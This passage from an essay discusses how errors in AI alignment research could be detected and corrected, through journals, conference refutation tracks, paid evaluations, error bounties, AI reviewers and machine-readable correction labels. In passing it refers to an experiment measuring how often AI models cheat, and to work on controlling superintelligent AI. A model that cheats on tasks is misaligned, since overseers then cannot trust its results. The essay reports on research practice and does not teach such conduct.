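One of the journal's organisers said early on that it had no plans yet to publish replications of empirical work. The organiser wanted a narrow scope at first and personally thought replications mattered less in machine learning than in the physical sciences, but left the decision to the future editorial board. In its later scope statement, the journal welcomes rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems, so its position may have softened. That scope still leaves little room for replications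 that get a different result from the original experiment.

Accepted papers become a permanent version of record, so a later correction would have a stable text to refer to. But the journal's posts about its features and scope don't explain how it would issue an erratum or a retraction. A list of policies the organisers had yet to settle covered appeals, awards and conflicts of interest, but not corrections. The full board hears appeals about editorial decisions, and an ombudsman from the advisory board may hear complaints about editors, but neither process is designed for readers who find errors after publication. The journal may since have adopted a correction policy, though it has little need for one until it publishes its first paper.

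The Alignment Journal's home page listed four papers under review on 22 October 2026, with three of their nine reviewer places filled. One paper extends an earlier theorem by dropping two of its assumptions, and another surveys the limitations of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. None of the four abstracts describes refuting a particular published result.

### Objections to the journal

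Some researchers doubt that peer review is worth adopting. A commenter on an earlier proposal, *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, had published several peer-reviewed physics papers. They said the only useful feedback they had ever received from a referee was about a typo in an equation and the rest was about gatekeeping, though they allowed that physics might just be doing peer review wrong. The Alignment Journal's payments and summaries are meant to improve the process, but its organisers acknowledge that a badly run journal could become another bottleneck where people chase status.

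Others worried about the volume of bad submissions. A reader of the Alignment Journal's plans wanted a filter for low-quality AI-written papers from the start, because they are getting easier to produce and harder to recognise. The journal replied that editors could reject them by hand at first and that it would build automatic tools when the workload required them. Someone else suggested that authors put down a deposit large enough to pay the reviewers if the paper turned out to be junk. An organiser liked the idea but thought it would alarm universities.

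Another commenter asked whether the journal would accept papers based on their experimental design, before the results were known, so that negative results would be as likely to appear as positive ones. An organiser gave this low priority because theoretical work seemed less prone to publication bias than psychology or economics. That is doubtful, because a reader who finds a flaw in an argument and doesn't write it up leaves the same kind of gap in the record as an unpublished experiment. The organiser did ask to hear from anyone who thought publication bias was a serious problem in alignment.

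An AI company that offered to fund the journal might hope to influence what the journal treats as prestigious. An organiser thought accepting the money would create more risk of bias than it was worth. A fund that pools money from many donors is paying for the first year.

### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want the big machine-learning conferences to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, since these conferences have almost no way to correct a paper after accepting it. Reviewers would assess submitted critiques, and accepted ones would carry the authority of the conference. The track would mainly help with propagation, because conference papers reach far more researchers than Twitter threads do. It may also improve detection by giving critics a publication that counts towards their careers.

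Their sample submission criticises a paper that ICLR selected for a talk in 2025. The paper is about min-p sampling, a method for choosing a language model's next word. They argue that the original team left out some of the data from its human evaluation, and that min-p does no better than simpler methods when all are tuned the same amount. A hurried referee could easily miss both problems.

A conference track for refutations would need strong safeguards, because a mistaken refutation would carry the conference's authority. Suppose critics submit 100 refutations and 70 are correct. If reviewers accept 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the others, the conference publishes 56 correct refutations and six mistaken ones. About one in ten published refutations would be wrong, and each mistaken one would damage someone's reputation. The original authors should therefore be able to reply before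 the decision, but not veto publication, and the conference should publish their reply beside the critique. Critics should have to share the code and data behind their claims and leave out guesses about motives.

A new track would need more reviewers, who are already scarce. It could also encourage critics to focus on famous papers, because refuting an obscure one earns little recognition. That would have some benefit, since errors in famous papers do more harm, but the faulty script behind an obscure post would remain uncorrected. ICML published the correction of the best-of-n formula without such a track, but that paper also contained new theorems, and most critics have only an error to report.

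Publishing a critique in the track wouldn't attach it to the original paper, either. The conference would still have to add a link to it on the paper's page, which takes little work and is arguably more important than the track.

### The reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS has taken a narrower approach with a reproducibility track at its 2026 conference. Authors can present a paper there only if Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) has already accepted it. TMLR is a journal that takes submissions all year and asks reviewers mainly whether the evidence supports the claims.

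This arrangement avoids one problem with a refutations track, where conference reviewers have only a few weeks to judge an accusation that may have taken months to prepare. It should also make the conference less likely to publicise a mistaken replication. But it is slower, because authors must pass a journal's review and then wait for the next conference.

A replication track is a poor fit for many of the errors in alignment research. The dispute over coherence theorems, for example, involves no experiment to rerun. The student who found the bug in the cheating script would have to turn a two-sentence comment into a full paper, which hardly seems worth it for a forum post. Having a replication accepted at TMLR also doesn't add a notice to the original work.

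### Reviews of work that is already public

The Unjournal selects research that could affect important decisions, pays experts to evaluate and rate it, and publishes their evaluations with a link to the original. It doesn't publish the research itself, and authors can still publish in a journal. The work can be in any format, including a web page, so a forum post could qualify.

Publishing a separate evaluation helps most with detecting errors. Readers who find the evaluation can get to the original, but those who start with the original may never learn that the evaluation exists unless the author or the forum adds a link to it.

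Independent evaluation can also arrive too late. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord published an essay on the EA Forum about how efficiently AI companies can improve models through reinforcement learning. He based his estimate partly on the slopes of published charts whose axes the companies had removed. The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (2026) describes this as the kind of argument the organisation is well placed to audit. But by April 2026 the chance for a quick response had passed, and no one had published an independent audit of the numbers, even though a series on the EA Forum in February had brought the essay more readers. The lack of an audit doesn't mean the estimate is wrong.

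Reinstein, who works on The Unjournal, says it is now looking for more research on the economics and governance of AI, so technical alignment posts may not be its first priority. Reinstein also guessed that hardly anyone uses the anonymous suggestion boxes that organisations like The Unjournal maintain, partly because useful criticism takes time to write. If so, making errors easy to report isn't enough, and someone may have to pay people to look for them.

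### Rewards for errors and AI reports

Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws. ERROR, a project at the University of Bern, applies the idea to science by paying experts to search published papers for mistakes, with a bonus that depends on how serious the mistakes are. A $1,000 reward for finding a serious error in the cheating post might well have persuaded someone to spend a day checking the logs, if the researcher had shared them.

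Someone has to decide which reports deserve the money. This is easy for a bug or a false lemma, but in the coherence dispute, that person would have to rule on the question the two sides disagree about. Rewards could also attract many trivial or mistaken AI-written reports, unless the organisers paid only for evidence that others can quickly reproduce.

Specialised AI reviewers are much cheaper than people. The Alignment Journal's organisers think one service, Refine.ink, is considerably better than a standard chatbot. It charges $30 to $50 for a report, which takes about half an hour. The organisers probably won't show human reviewers the AI report until those reviewers have submitted their own, so that it doesn't steer everyone towards the same points. This is a good precaution if AI reviewers share blind spots.

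At these prices, checking the 300 forum posts that other research relies on most would be affordable by any of three methods.

| Method | Cost per post | Cost of 300 posts |
|---|---|---|
| AI report | $30–$50 | $9,000–$15,000 |
| Reviews at ODYSSEY's rates | $850 | $255,000 |
| Reviews at the Alignment Journal's planned rates | $3,000 | $900,000 |

The totals leave out staff costs, and the first also leaves out the cost of having people confirm what the AI reported. It probably makes sense to run the AI reports first and spend the larger sums on posts where the AI finds a plausible error, although this would miss errors that AI reviewers tend to overlook. Under any of these methods, a correction would appear on a post only if the author or the forum agreed to display it.

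### Labels that software can read

A machine-readable label is a short record in a standard format. On the cheating post, it could contain the original claim (8%), the corrected figure (31%), the date, who made the correction, and a link to the recount. Schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites use to describe their pages to search engines, already has a way to link a work to its correction, so a forum wouldn't have to invent the format.

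Labels could help a great deal with attaching corrections to claims and spreading them to later work, though they don't help detect errors. The forum could display the correction beside the claim and alert anyone whose post links to it. A program like Wikipedia's RetractionBot could look for surveys that still give the old figure, and the developers of a training dataset could keep the label with the text. Larger models have used such labels well when the labels appeared in the question, but it is less clear whether they help during training. The forum would need to do some programming, and an author would need a few minutes to fill in the form. Persuading authors to fill it in could be harder than building it.

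A journal decides whether a retraction is justified, but nobody on a forum has that authority, so a label has to show who is calling for the correction. The cases below test what such a label could accurately include.

| Case | Who would add the label | What it could state | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheating post, with a willing author | The author | The rate was 31%, not 8% | Whether surveys and slides pick up the change |
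| The cheating post, after its author has left the site | The student | A recount of the logs gives 31% | Whether the recount is right |
| janus's post on mode collapse | janus | OpenAI didn't use RLHF for text-davinci-002 | Whether RLHF causes mode collapse in other models |
| Yudkowsky's essay on coherence | Thornley | The cited theorems don't support the general claim | Whether capable AIs will have nearly complete preferences |
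| The mistaken recount of 44% | The author, persuaded by a reader | The first rate was 44%, not 40% | The bug in the second batch |

Labels work best when the author admits the error, because the author's statement settles what they still claim, even if the new figure is also wrong. When a critic adds the label, it shows only that someone disagrees, so software should never treat it as a correction. A language model that did so would default to the most recent objection.

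If anyone could mark any post as disputed, every popular post would soon be marked and readers would learn to ignore the label. To prevent this, a forum could require critics to quote the exact sentence they dispute and give a reason in a line or two, then show the author's reply next to it. Moderators would check only that the quotation is accurate and that the objection addresses it. They wouldn't have to decide who was right, which they may be neither willing nor qualified to do.

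Readers would still need to know which disputes matter. Forum members could vote on this, but an accurate objection from an unpopular critic might then be voted down and overlooked, as comments can be now. The forum could instead list by date every objection that passes the moderators' check, and accept that some will be weak. Even this would be a clear improvement on the list of pingbacks for Yudkowsky's essay.

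### Speed and false reassurance

The strongest reason to leave publication informal is speed. One of the Alignment Journal's organisers hoped to eventually cut the time from submission to publication to about a month, which would be very fast for a journal but very slow for a forum. The delay matters less to readers because the preprint is available throughout. Critics can also comment on the day they find an error and submit a formal refutation later. The larger drawback of formal publication is that it takes authors' and reviewers' time away from research.

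A formal venue can also make errors more persuasive. The NeurIPS reviewers who missed invented references in 2025 could certainly have missed a bug. Suppose that 20 of 100 forum posts contain a serious error, and a typical reader is wary enough to spot ten of them. That reader believes the other ten false results. If the same work goes to a journal, its reviewers might catch ten of the 20 errors, but a reader who trusts the journal might spot only one of the remaining ten and still believe nine false results. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how trust in a venue can cancel nearly all the benefit of its reviews.

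The Alignment Journal's organisers can't currently tell whether this is happening. They plan to measure how quickly reviewers respond, how much editors agree about the quality of reviews, and how satisfied authors are. They would also need to count the serious errors that people find in the journal's papers after publication, perhaps by paying a second group of experts to recheck a random sample each year.

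The review summary offers some protection because, under the journal's rules, it should include a warning when authors haven't shared the code or data needed to reproduce the work. A venue that published the cheating experiment with such a warning might still have missed the bug, but the engineer would have known that nobody outside the original team could have recounted the runs.
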